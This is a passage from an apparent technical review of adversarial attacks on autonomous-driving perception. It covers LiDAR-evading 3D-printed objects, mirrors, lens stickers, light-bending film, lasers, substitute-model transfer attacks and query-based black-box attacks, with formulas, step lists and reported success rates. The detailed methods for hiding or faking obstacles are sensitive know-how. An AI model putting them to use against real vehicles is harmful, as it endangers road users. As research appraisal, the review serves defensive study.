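The main difficulty was computing a gradient. LiDAR detectors usually divide space into cells and summarise the points in each one, for example by their count or average height. If a cell contains 12 points, moving one of them doesn't change the count until the point crosses the cell's border, when the count drops to 11. The gradient of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to decide which way to move the points. Cao and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no test for whether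 a point lies in a cell, which made the summaries differentiable.

Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the same method with a loss made of three terms:

loss = detection confidence + roughness + change in shape

The roughness term penalises corners that stick out from their neighbours, which makes the object easier to 3D-print. The last term keeps the new shape close to the original. In a road test with a vehicle-mounted LiDAR, the detector missed Cao and colleagues' printed object in 107 of 108 frames.

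*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) introduced flat mirrors to research on LiDAR attacks. They can make an object disappear or create a false one without any optimisation. A mirror placed in front of an obstacle can deflect the pulses away so that no echo returns. A mirror can also create a false object by redirecting pulses to a real one elsewhere. If a mirror 10 metres away redirects a pulse to a wall 8 metres further on, the echo returns by the same route and the sensor records a point 18 metres straight ahead, where there may be nothing.

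Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested both effects on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. According to the abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), a 0.18-square-metre mirror produced false objects that the software classified as a vehicle with 74% confidence. The points come from real echoes of the sensor's own pulses, and the researchers describe defending against such physically real but misleading inputs as an open problem.

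### Does a second sensor protect the first?

Many self-driving systems combine cameras and LiDAR, an approach called sensor fusion. The security argument for fusion is that, as long as one sensor is correct, some method of combining them can recover the right answer. A sticker that fools the camera leaves the LiDAR points intact, and false laser echoes need not affect the camera image.

Cao and colleagues set out to disprove the assumption that an attacker cannot fool the LiDAR and the camera at once. Changing an object's shape moves the LiDAR points and also alters the object's outline and shading in the camera image. At each step, their program simulated the output of both sensors for the same mesh, based on their positions on the vehicle, so that one printed object would fool both.

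The researchers had full knowledge of the fusion software, which came from two open-source systems, Autoware and Baidu Apollo. Using 100 recorded driving scenes for each of three object types, they hid the object from the combined system more than 91% of the time. They tested printed objects against camera and LiDAR together only in a miniature setting, where the attack worked at 17 to 18 of 20 randomly chosen positions (85% to 90%). The near-perfect result on the road was for LiDAR alone, so the evidence that the attack works on a full-size combined system is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

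Xie and colleagues tested the value of a second sensor more directly. They attacked related models with and without LiDAR in a driving simulator, using patches on vehicles and pedestrians to mislead the cameras and specially shaped objects to mislead the LiDAR. The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and inputs | What the attack changed | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
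| BEVDet, cameras | Nothing | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BEVDet, cameras | Images | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BEVDet4D, cameras with memory of the previous frame | Last image only | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| BEVDet4D, cameras with memory of the previous frame | All images | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DAL, cameras and LiDAR | All images | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DAL, cameras and LiDAR | All images and LiDAR | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the attack targeted only the images, the model with LiDAR still found cars about as well as the basic camera model did without an attack. When the attack also targeted the LiDAR, the model found none. Xie and colleagues give no score for DAL without an attack, so the patches may have reduced its accuracy more than the table shows. They also did not attack the LiDAR alone, which would have tested whether the cameras help the model withstand an attack on the LiDAR.

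A second sensor therefore offers real protection against an attacker who can target only one, but much less against an object designed to fool both. An attacker could also use a separate method for each sensor. Cao and colleagues considered this harder because the two attacks need precise timing, but *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack on camera and LiDAR. Adding radar would give the attacker a third sensor to fool, but radar can also be attacked. *SoK* (2026) reviews attacks that use radio signals to create phantom obstacles on radar or make real vehicles vanish from it.

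### Stickers on the lens

An attacker with access to the camera can fool a perception system without altering the scene. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, covered a camera lens with a transparent sticker carrying six small printed dots. The sticker appears in every picture, so a single design can affect every object of a chosen class from many angles and distances.

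The lens severely limits the pattern. A dot that close to it is far out of focus and appears as a large, faint, blurry spot. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot makes the spot more transparent but no smaller. The fine detail that most digital attacks depend on is therefore impossible. Li and colleagues modelled each spot as a blend of the original picture and the dot's colour γ:

new pixel = (1 − α) · old pixel + α · γ, with α = α_max · exp(−(q²/r²)^β)

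The opacity α is highest at the centre of the spot and falls with distance q from it. The constants r and β set the spot's size and how gradually it fades. At an opacity of 30%, a spot with a colour value of 200 changes a pixel from 100 to 130.

Before designing the attack, the team measured how printed dots changed the camera's image. They photographed scenes with and without a dot in front of the lens, for 50 dots in all, and fitted the constants to these pairs of photographs. The optimisation could then choose only each dot's position and one of ten printable colours. For each dot in turn, it tried 2,025 positions in every colour and kept the best combination, then fine-tuned the positions with gradients.

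The team filmed three kinds of object through stickers designed to produce different wrong labels, recording 1,000 frames per video. The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet model they had full access to.

| Object filmed | Target label | Frames labelled as the target | Labelled correctly | Labelled as something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 548 | 271 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 522 | 320 | 158 |
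| Street sign | Guitar pick | 605 | 194 | 201 |
| Street sign | Envelope | 525 | 222 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 427 | 330 | 243 |

On average, the classifier gave the target label in 53% of frames and the correct one in 27%. Li and colleagues did not report results for videos filmed through a clean lens, so the stickers may not have caused some of the other errors. Such errors would rarely produce the target label, however, since in digital tests the classifier never labelled an unaltered keyboard a mouse or an unaltered street sign a guitar pick.

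Attacks usually work less well in the physical world than in simulation. Here, the stickers made the classifier label 54.8% of the video frames as a mouse, while simulated dots did so for 36% of ImageNet keyboard photos. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the photos showed many different keyboards and each video showed a single object.

### Film that turns the view

At VehicleSec 2026, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich won the best-paper award for an attack that shifts where objects appear to be but barely affects object recognition. They covered cameras and LiDAR sensors with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. The film changes each sensor's viewing direction, but the vehicle's software still calculates positions from the original direction. With a 20° shift, an object 20 metres straight ahead appears about 7 metres to one side.

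The team tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. According to USENIX's summary, shifts of 20° had a large effect on lane detection from camera images and on LiDAR odometry, which estimates the vehicle's own movement from successive scans. Object detectors remained nearly as confident as before, although the objects appeared in the wrong place, so a drop in confidence would be a poor warning sign. Comparing the two sensors might not help either if film covered both, because their views would shift together. Unlike the dotted sticker, the film requires no knowledge of the model, because it distorts the data before the model receives them.

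### Attacks with light alone

An attacker can mislead a sensor with light without placing anything in the scene or on the vehicle, but has to keep the light source on and aimed. *DoubleStar* (2022) uses lens flare, the ghostly spots that bright light causes inside a lens, to make stereo cameras calculate false distances. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) combines lens flare with the camera's automatic exposure to create false objects or alter how real ones appear.

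Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, used LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker appears as stripes across the sign. Lasers can also put misleading patterns into a camera's image. Early versions of this attack needed constant adjustment, but Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the beam*, showed that a fixed laser can disrupt object detection.

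## Attacking through a substitute model

An attacker who cannot obtain the model inside a commercial product can download or train a substitute that does the same task. The attacker builds an adversarial example on the substitute with an ordinary white-box method, then shows the example to the target. If the example transfers, the attacker needs no further access. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and object detectors, though researchers have also tried this on game-playing agents and robot policies.

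Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013 that adversarial examples can transfer between networks. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained separate networks on each, and found the smallest changes to the images that fooled a network from the first half. A network of the same design trained on the other half got only 5.9% of the altered digits wrong, compared with about 2% of the clean ones. When the researchers enlarged the changes by more than half, its error rate rose to 43%, although random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. An attack that only just fools the substitute is therefore a poor choice. A network with different layers but trained on the first half misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples, so in this test sharing training data mattered more than sharing a design.

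### Training a substitute on the target's answers

An attacker may not have a large labelled dataset. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got round this by using the target to label the data:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
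4. Make a new image from each existing one, add it to the set and return to step 2.

The new images come from the formula:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x))

Here y is the target's label for image x, F_y is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is the step size. The step changes the image in a direction that strongly affects the substitute's output, because more data is most useful there. Images made with random noise did not work. Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 become 6,400 after six rounds.

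The team tested this on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier for them and returned only labels. The classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial digits. When the attack started from digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%, even though that substitute was only 67% accurate, compared with 95% for the target. A substitute can therefore be useful to an attacker even if it classifies poorly. With even simpler substitutes and 800 queries each, the team reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. Against a traffic-sign classifier they had trained themselves, the rate was 64% to 69%.

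These perturbations could change each pixel by 30% of the full brightness range, almost five times the limit in the 2016 photo test. The researchers also knew more about the targets than the brand names suggest, because they had uploaded the training digits themselves. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) contrasts the Google service in this test with Cloud Vision, which Google trained on its own data. Amazon's model also turned out to be a logistic regression, the same kind of simple linear classifier as the substitute.

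Transfer between different kinds of model varies widely. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) found that a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples built on a logistic regression model. A neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of adversarial examples, depending on the model used to build them.

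### Why attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer by how closely the gradients of the two models align. A four-pixel example shows the idea. Suppose the target's score is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights (3, −1, −2, 1), and the attacker wants to raise it. The substitute has weights (2, −1, 1, 1). Following the signs of these weights, the attacker raises the first, third and fourth pixels by ε and lowers the second by ε. The target's score rises by:

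3ε + ε − 2ε + ε = 3ε

With full knowledge, the attacker would lower the third pixel instead and gain 3ε + ε + 2ε + ε = 7ε. The one wrong sign removes more than half of the effect, so matching the full-knowledge attack would take a perturbation 7/3 times as strong. The substitute's first weight is also wrong, but this does not weaken the attack because a sign attack uses only the signs of the weights.

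If the limit applies to the perturbation's total Euclidean length instead, Demontis and colleagues show that the share of the effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

gain through the substitute ÷ gain with full knowledge = (g_s · g_t) / (‖g_s‖ · ‖g_t‖)

Here g_s and g_t are the gradients of the substitute and the target. In the example, the ratio is 6/(√7 · √15), or about 0.59. The formula assumes that the loss is roughly linear over the size of the perturbation. A target with large gradients is also easier to fool through any substitute. Simpler substitutes tend to work better because an attack on a complex one can get stuck at a peak in the loss that the target does not share.

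This account does not explain why two separately trained networks have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain faint patterns that help predict the class but that people do not notice. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so an attack that alters these patterns affects all of those networks.

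To test this, they altered every training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a wrong label, and then recorded that label as the correct one. In one version, every class had its own fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat" while still looking like dogs. A new network trained only on these images was 43.7% accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled test images in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. The visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong classes, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns. Attacks built on the original type of network also transferred more often to network designs that learned more from this dataset.

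Shared patterns are only part of the explanation. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that do not rely on them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns help only within one style of training, so attacks barely transfer between, for example, networks that learn from labels and networks that learn by comparing images. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes another mechanism, in which networks pack many features into limited space and the features interfere with one another in ways that depend on the data. Its experiments show that this interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is always the cause. All these accounts suggest that attacks should transfer best between models with similar training.

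### Improving transfer

Using several substitutes helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose the attacker in the four-pixel example has a second substitute with weights (−1, −2, −3, 1). An attack built on it alone would gain only ε on the target. Adding its weights to the first substitute's gives (1, −3, −2, 2), whose signs all match the target's, so the combined attack gains the full 7ε. If both substitutes had the wrong sign for the same pixel, their sum would too.

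Another method varies the input during optimisation, for example by resizing the image or masking parts of it. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) shows why this can help. Two networks recognised a snake, but one relied mainly on its belly and the other on its head and tail. An attack that disturbs only the belly could fail on the second network. Varying the input makes the attack disturb more of the animal.

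A third group of methods disturbs intermediate features, the values a network computes in its middle layers. The reasoning is that networks with different final layers may still respond to the same edges, textures and shapes. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) also describes methods that compute the gradient differently, for instance by skipping some of the network's non-linear steps.

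Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training makes a model a better substitute. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer well to many targets, because these models rely more on the visible object. *RobustBlack* (2024) finds that such models make worse substitutes when the target has not been adversarially trained.

### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

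For any picture, 999 of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 labels are wrong. An attack meant to cause any error succeeds if one of them scores higher than the correct label, while an attack meant to produce a chosen label needs that label to score higher than all the others. The substitute and the attacked model may roughly agree on the boundary of the class "dog" but disagree on which class is on the other side. An attack built on the substitute can therefore make the attacked model misclassify a picture without producing the chosen label.

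The evidence fits this. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports that untargeted attacks transferred easily between models in large ImageNet tests, while targeted attacks did not produce their chosen labels on other models. In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018), a targeted image fooled the network it was built on with high confidence, but a network of another design classified it correctly. The difference disappears when there are only two classes, because there is only one wrong answer. Hiding an object from a detector also requires no particular wrong label, which makes it a more promising goal for a substitute attack. The three physical studies from 2026 described below all measure how much detection worsens.

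### Patches for driving detectors

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch on two substitutes, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Their method, AdvAD, also varies the images, blanks out random parts of the patch, and adjusts the weight of each substitute during optimisation. The only unseen target was SSD, another widely used detector.

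They also tried the other combinations of the three detectors, so their results show the effect of leaving each one out. The table gives mean average precision on image files from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Detector | Plain grey patch | Optimised patch, detector among the substitutes | Optimised patch, detector left out |
|---|---|---|---|
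| YOLOv5 | 58.9% | 22.9% to 33.1% | 28.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.0% | 28.3% to 29.4% | 33.9% |
| SSD | 56.9% | 21.0% to 30.7% | 32.1% |

Leaving a detector out when building the patch weakened the attack on it only moderately. One patch built without YOLOv5 even worked better against it than another built with it. Using two substitutes also helped, as AdvAD reduced SSD's score to 32.1%, compared with 37.5% for an earlier method that used only YOLOv5. Removing the adjustable weights changed each score by less than half a point, so they contributed little.

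The evidence from real prints is much more limited. Zhu and colleagues photographed printed images and placed printed patches in indoor and outdoor scenes with people and vehicles. They say success rates were high, but they give only example pictures and no numbers.

### Patches for pedestrian detectors

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) built each patch, called TriPatch, using a single substitute model. The loss used to build it has three main parts. The first lowers the detector's confidence that it has found a person, the second moves the predicted boxes away from the person, and the third interferes with non-maximum suppression, the step that removes overlapping boxes.

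They used seven versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN, each as both substitute and target. The paper's text and table differ on which detector in each pair was the substitute, but the averages below, calculated from the paper's results, are the same either way. They give mean average precision on image files from COCO and from INRIA, a set of pedestrian photos. A score of 100% would mean the patch had no effect.

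| Substitute and target | INRIA | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| The same version of YOLO | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Two different versions of YOLO | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Faster R-CNN for both | 28.4% | 8.3% |
| One version of YOLO and Faster R-CNN | 25.0% | 16.5% |

Patches transferred well between versions of YOLO but less well between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The difference in design cannot explain all of that gap, because on INRIA, Faster R-CNN was hard to fool even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

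In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square. The team ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and three angles, up to 30° to either side. They report high success, especially from straight ahead, but show the rates only in a chart. The test shows that a printed patch can work at very short range. It does not show that the patch works on an unfamiliar model, because the team names neither the detector nor the substitute model used to make the patch.

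### Camouflage built on four detectors

The most detailed physical results come from *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Liu, Wang and colleagues designed camouflage for a whole vehicle, using what they call a joint multi-objective and multi-model framework. They measured the cosine between the gradients of each pair of detectors in a large pool, then chose four that were least alike as substitutes. Two are convolutional networks (CNNs), YOLOv3 and ConvNeXt, which scan an image with small filters. The other two, Swin-T and ViTDet, are transformers, which compare different parts of the image with one another. They used the rest of the pool as unseen targets.

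Such different models can have conflicting gradients. One detector's gradient may favor a darker door and another's a lighter one, so adding the two would cancel both. Liu and colleagues divide the texture into small blocks. In each block, they convert the four gradients into four perpendicular ones of equal length, so that none cancels or outweighs another. They then add these up, giving more weight to the detectors that are still hard to fool. The loss lowers the detectors' confidence and flattens their intermediate features across the vehicle.

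The table gives the share of test images in which the camouflage pushed a detector's confidence below 50%.

| Test | Substitutes | Unseen CNNs | Unseen transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, full method | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| Simulator, without the feature term | 57.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Simulator, without random masking | 70.0% | 75.9% | 73.4% |
| Printed film on a 1:18 model car | 65.7% | 72.8% | 70.6% |

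Success was higher on the unseen detectors than on the substitutes, but the unseen ones may be easier to fool, so the result does not show that knowing the target is a disadvantage. A fair test would require camouflage built with full knowledge of each target, which the paper does not provide.

The feature term seems to strengthen the attack in general, though Liu and colleagues credit it with improving transfer. Removing it reduced success by 18.9 points on the substitutes and by only 13.3 and 15.1 points on the two groups of unseen detectors. The evidence for using varied substitutes is more convincing. Attacks made with a pair of very similar detectors transferred far worse than attacks made with pairs that included a different design, and adding a fifth substitute to the four brought little improvement.

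Printing made the camouflage about ten points less effective in each group. The printed test used a small model car, so it does not show how well the camouflage would work at full size.

### How unfamiliar were the targets?

All three studies optimised the patch or camouflage without the unseen target's gradients, but the targets were not truly unknown. Seven of the eight pedestrian detectors belong to the YOLO family. The unseen targets for the vehicle camouflage included Swin-S, a larger relative of the substitute Swin-T with the same type of detection head. Liu and colleagues also chose their substitutes using the gradients of every detector in the pool, including the later targets, which an attacker with no access to the target could not have done.

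None of the three papers reports that the substitute and target models were trained on separate data, and public versions of these detectors are commonly trained on the same datasets. This matters because *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on what the two models had in common. The most important factor was a shared backbone (the main part of the network that extracts features) for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another.

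The 2026 results therefore suggest that an attacker who knows the task and can guess that the target resembles some public detector needs neither the target's parameters nor its exact design. This is a narrower claim than "no model access". The results provide much weaker evidence about a manufacturer's private model with an unusual design and its own training data, and none of the three studies reports a success rate against one.

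## Attacking by querying the target model

An attack through a substitute model fails if the adversarial example does not transfer to the target. An attacker who can send images to the target and read its outputs can instead build the example using the target itself. The number of queries needed depends mainly on what the outputs contain. Some services return a confidence score with each label, which allows score-based attacks. Others, such as photo-tagging apps, return only labels, so the attacker has to use a decision-based attack.

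### Estimating the gradient one value at a time

If raising a pixel value slightly lowers the score of the correct class, the attacker has learned one entry of the gradient without seeing inside the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated each entry from two queries:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

This is the method of finite differences, where f is a loss that the attacker calculates from the returned scores, eᵢ picks out the i-th value of the image x, and h is a small step.

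This method is slow for images because they contain so many values. Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which contain 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. At two queries per value, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. If the model takes 20 milliseconds per image, a single step takes about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

Chen and colleagues therefore updated only 128 values at a time. They also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and enlarged it to cover the image. With 1,500 updates per image, or about 384,000 queries, they made Inception v3 misclassify 88.9% of 150 images. Estimating one full gradient would have taken more queries than that. Making the model output a chosen label also took more queries. For an image of a bagel that had resisted the simpler attack, they needed about 3.9 million queries to get the label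 "grand piano".

### Random directions

An attacker can also change all the values at once, in a random direction u, and measure how the score responds. labsix, the group behind the 3D-printed turtle, did this in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* with a method called natural evolution strategies (NES):

gradient ≈ (1/(2nσ)) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

F is the score of the target class, σ is the step size and n is the number of directions. Each direction counts in proportion to how much it raises the score.

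A linear model with three pixels and weights (3, −1, −2) shows how the average approaches the true gradient. Each entry of u is 1 or −1 here to keep the numbers simple, whereas NES draws the entries from a normal distribution.

| Direction u | Slope along u | Slope × u | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | 4 | (4, 4, −4) | (4, 4, −4) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 2 | (2, −2, 2) | (3, 1, −1) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 6 | (6, −6, −6) | (4, −1.3, −2.7) |
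| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (3, −1, −2) |

After two directions, the estimate has the wrong sign for the second pixel. An attacker who followed its signs would still gain 4ε of the possible 6ε.

On a real image, sampling 50 random directions takes 100 queries and gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient. If the image has 268,203 values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(50/268,203), or 0.014, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the attacker can take more than 5,000 steps using such estimates with the queries needed for one full gradient. Over many steps, the errors largely cancel because they point in unrelated directions, while the small components along the true gradient add up.

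A service may return scores for only a few top labels, which usually don't include the attacker's chosen label. labsix solved this problem by starting from a picture of the target class. The attack gradually blends in the original picture while keeping the target label among those returned. labsix used it to make Google Cloud Vision label a photo of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%, changing each pixel value by up to 10% of the brightness range. This was the only example the team reported for the service.

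### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without gradient estimates. Their attack keeps a change if it helps and otherwise discards it:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting the colour channels up or down by ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and shift each colour channel inside it to ε above or below the original.
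3. Query the model. Keep the square if it narrows the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes.

On a 299-pixel image, the first squares are about 67 pixels wide. The shape matters because a uniformly changed square completely fills more of a convolutional network's small square filters than scattered pixels do. The full method took an average of 73 queries against ResNet-50. Changing the same number of randomly scattered values, each with its own sign, raised the average to 401.

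On VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the median attack took a single query, so the starting stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. However, stripes that fine would print poorly.

### When the answer is only a label

Without scores, most small changes to an image produce no visible response, because the label stays the same. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore started from an image that the model already misclassifies and moved it towards the original. Their Boundary Attack works as follows:

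1. Start with random noise that the model does not give the correct label. To obtain a chosen label, start with a real picture of that class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original picture the same.
3. Query the model. If the label is now correct, go back and try another direction.
4. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep the new image only if the label remains wrong.
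5. Adjust the step sizes and repeat until no further progress towards the original is possible.

The boundary between right and wrong labels is almost flat over short distances, so about half of all short sideways steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It also shortens the steps towards the original input when too many of them fail.

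The perturbations end up about as small as those from white-box attacks, but the search takes many queries. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for a strong white-box attack. An attacker who only needs a change too faint to notice can stop much earlier. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial Clarifai models that identify brands and celebrities, using only the names the models returned. These models were harder to fool, and some of the altered pictures were slightly noisy. Later attacks use fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares two directions without locating the exact boundary along either.

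labsix instead created a substitute for the missing score. They added slight random noise to the image many times and recorded how often the target label survived. Each such score took 50 queries, which roughly accounts for the jump from the third row to the fourth in this table of attacks on Inception v3.

| Attack | Answer used | Goal | Success, share of images | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
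| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label | 99.7% | Median 24, average 197 |
| NES | All scores | Chosen label | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
| NES | Top label and its score | Chosen label | 93.6% | Median 49,624 |
| NES | Top label only | Chosen label | 90% | Median 2.7 million |

The attacks in all four rows could change brightness by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 levels. The first row is not directly comparable with the others because it counts any wrong label as a success. In 2018, Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its services. At that price, the attack in the second row would cost about $28 per image and the one in the last row about $6,500.

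### Queries with real objects

These attacks assume that the attacker can submit an exact image and get a repeatable answer. Neither assumption holds for a physical object, because testing a new pattern may require a new print and a new photo, and two photos of the same print differ slightly. Chen and colleagues used a step of h = 0.0001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about a fortieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image and too small for any printer to reproduce.

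Larger steps help, but the attacker still has to average out the noise. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across photos of the same object, and a change to the pattern lowers it by 0.01. To measure that drop with a standard error of 0.005, the attacker needs 200 photos of each version. Decision-based attacks face the same problem near the decision boundary, where the label can flip from one photo to the next.

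Using a projector avoids the need to print each pattern. *SPAA* (2020) describes an earlier projector attack that still needed hundreds of real projections and photos for each chosen label, and could not easily run them in parallel. *SPAA* itself trains a network to predict how a projected pattern will look in a photo, so most of the search can take place on a computer.

Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020), in *GRAPHITE*, also ran their search without physical tests. They attacked a traffic-sign classifier that returned only labels. Their program starts by laying a picture of the target sign over the real one. It then removes every piece the attack doesn't need and adjusts the colours of what remains. It scores each candidate by simulating many changes of viewpoint and lighting, as in EOT, and counting how often the target label appears. This turns a yes-or-no answer into a percentage that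 can rise gradually.

Across all 1,806 pairs of signs, the attack took 126,000 queries per pair on average and produced the target label under 77.8% of the simulated changes. Feng and colleagues printed some of the results as stickers, and those designed to produce "speed limit 30" did so in 201 of 210 field photos. When the attack did not have to survive changes of view, it succeeded on 92.2% of the pairs with 566 queries each, so most of the queries went toward physical robustness. Every query used an image file. Taking 126,000 real photos instead, at ten seconds each, would require more than two weeks without a break, not counting printing time.

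The attacker also has to be able to see the model's output. Brendel and colleagues name self-driving cars as a natural target for decision-based attacks, because outsiders can observe a car's decisions but not its model. However, the decisions outsiders can observe are whether the car brakes or turns, and these depend on much more than how the model labels one sign. A person in front of a security camera may see no output at all.

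### Searching over fewer numbers

An attacker can save queries by describing the pattern with only a few numbers. In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) hid aircraft from overhead detectors using four plain coloured squares per aircraft. Each square has two coordinates and three colour values, which makes 20 numbers per aircraft, compared with 4,800 for a freely coloured patch of 40 by 40 pixels.

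They searched with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate arrangements, combines them into new ones and retains those that lower the detector's confidence most. To narrow the search, they first slid plain squares across each aircraft and recorded where the confidence fell most. The attack hid 78.9% of 407 aircraft from YOLOv3u, 79.6% from YOLOv5u and 88.2% from Faster R-CNN. Squares of random noise hid at most 11.3%, so the attack did more than cover part of the aircraft. Skipping the narrowing step raised the figure for Faster R-CNN to 95.1%, perhaps because the final scores reveal little about how that detector proposes its boxes.

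For a physical test, Guo and colleagues cut the squares from coloured paper and stuck them on four model aircraft at the positions found digitally. YOLOv5u missed all four, even though the colours and positions differed slightly from the digital ones. The camera never moved, so the test does not show whether the squares work from other views.

*Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) similarly searches over the few physical parameters of a coloured patch on the camera. An attack can also search over the inputs of an image generator, so that every candidate is a natural-looking picture. One such attack on a small version of YOLO still used about 110,000 queries, though it produced a single patch for use on many images.

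### A patch with a query budget

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, an attack on detectors that return scores but limit the number of queries. PatchBandit fits a separate patch to each image. In each round, it chooses a position on a grid, favouring places that resemble those where earlier patches worked. It then improves the patch's pixels with natural evolution strategies (NES). If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch, up to 160 pixels across.

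A patch counted as a success only if it lowered the detector's confidence in its original top class by at least 0.25 and to no more than 0.10. This was measured on the plain image, without averaging over simulated views.

| Detector | Success, adaptive size | Median share of image covered | Success, fixed at 160 pixels | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 71.1% | 14.8% |
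| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 79.6% | 14.8% |
| YOLOS, a transformer | 59.1% | 8.3% | 55.4% | 14.8% |

The paper gives two median query counts for the same attack: 1,079 and 49 for YOLOv5, and 177 and 8 for Faster R-CNN. Each larger number is exactly one more than 22 times the smaller, so the smaller ones are probably rounds of 22 queries. For YOLOS, the paper gives 290 in both places, which may also be a count of rounds. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the figure of 49 to claim that the attack needs over three orders of magnitude fewer queries than the generator attack, which uses 110,000. With 1,079, the reduction is about a hundredfold, and the comparison is between a patch for one image and a patch for many.

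Enlarging the patch sooner halved the median number of queries for YOLOv5 to 529 without reducing success. Starting at the full 160 pixels cut it to 133, but made the patch much more conspicuous and lowered the success rate. A version that ignored the image's features when choosing the patch's position did slightly better on YOLOv5, at 78.9%, although the paper credits the choice of position with a key role. The paper doesn't compare its patches with random ones of the same size, which would show how many objects the patch hid simply by covering them.

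In a small physical pilot, the team optimised a patch for a bottle entirely in simulation, then printed it and tested it in four conditions at 40 to 54 centimetres. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle a chair from the front and a TV monitor at a slight tilt. On two other bottles, it still detected a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place. Neither result would count as a success by the study's digital standard.

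### Access compared with substitute models

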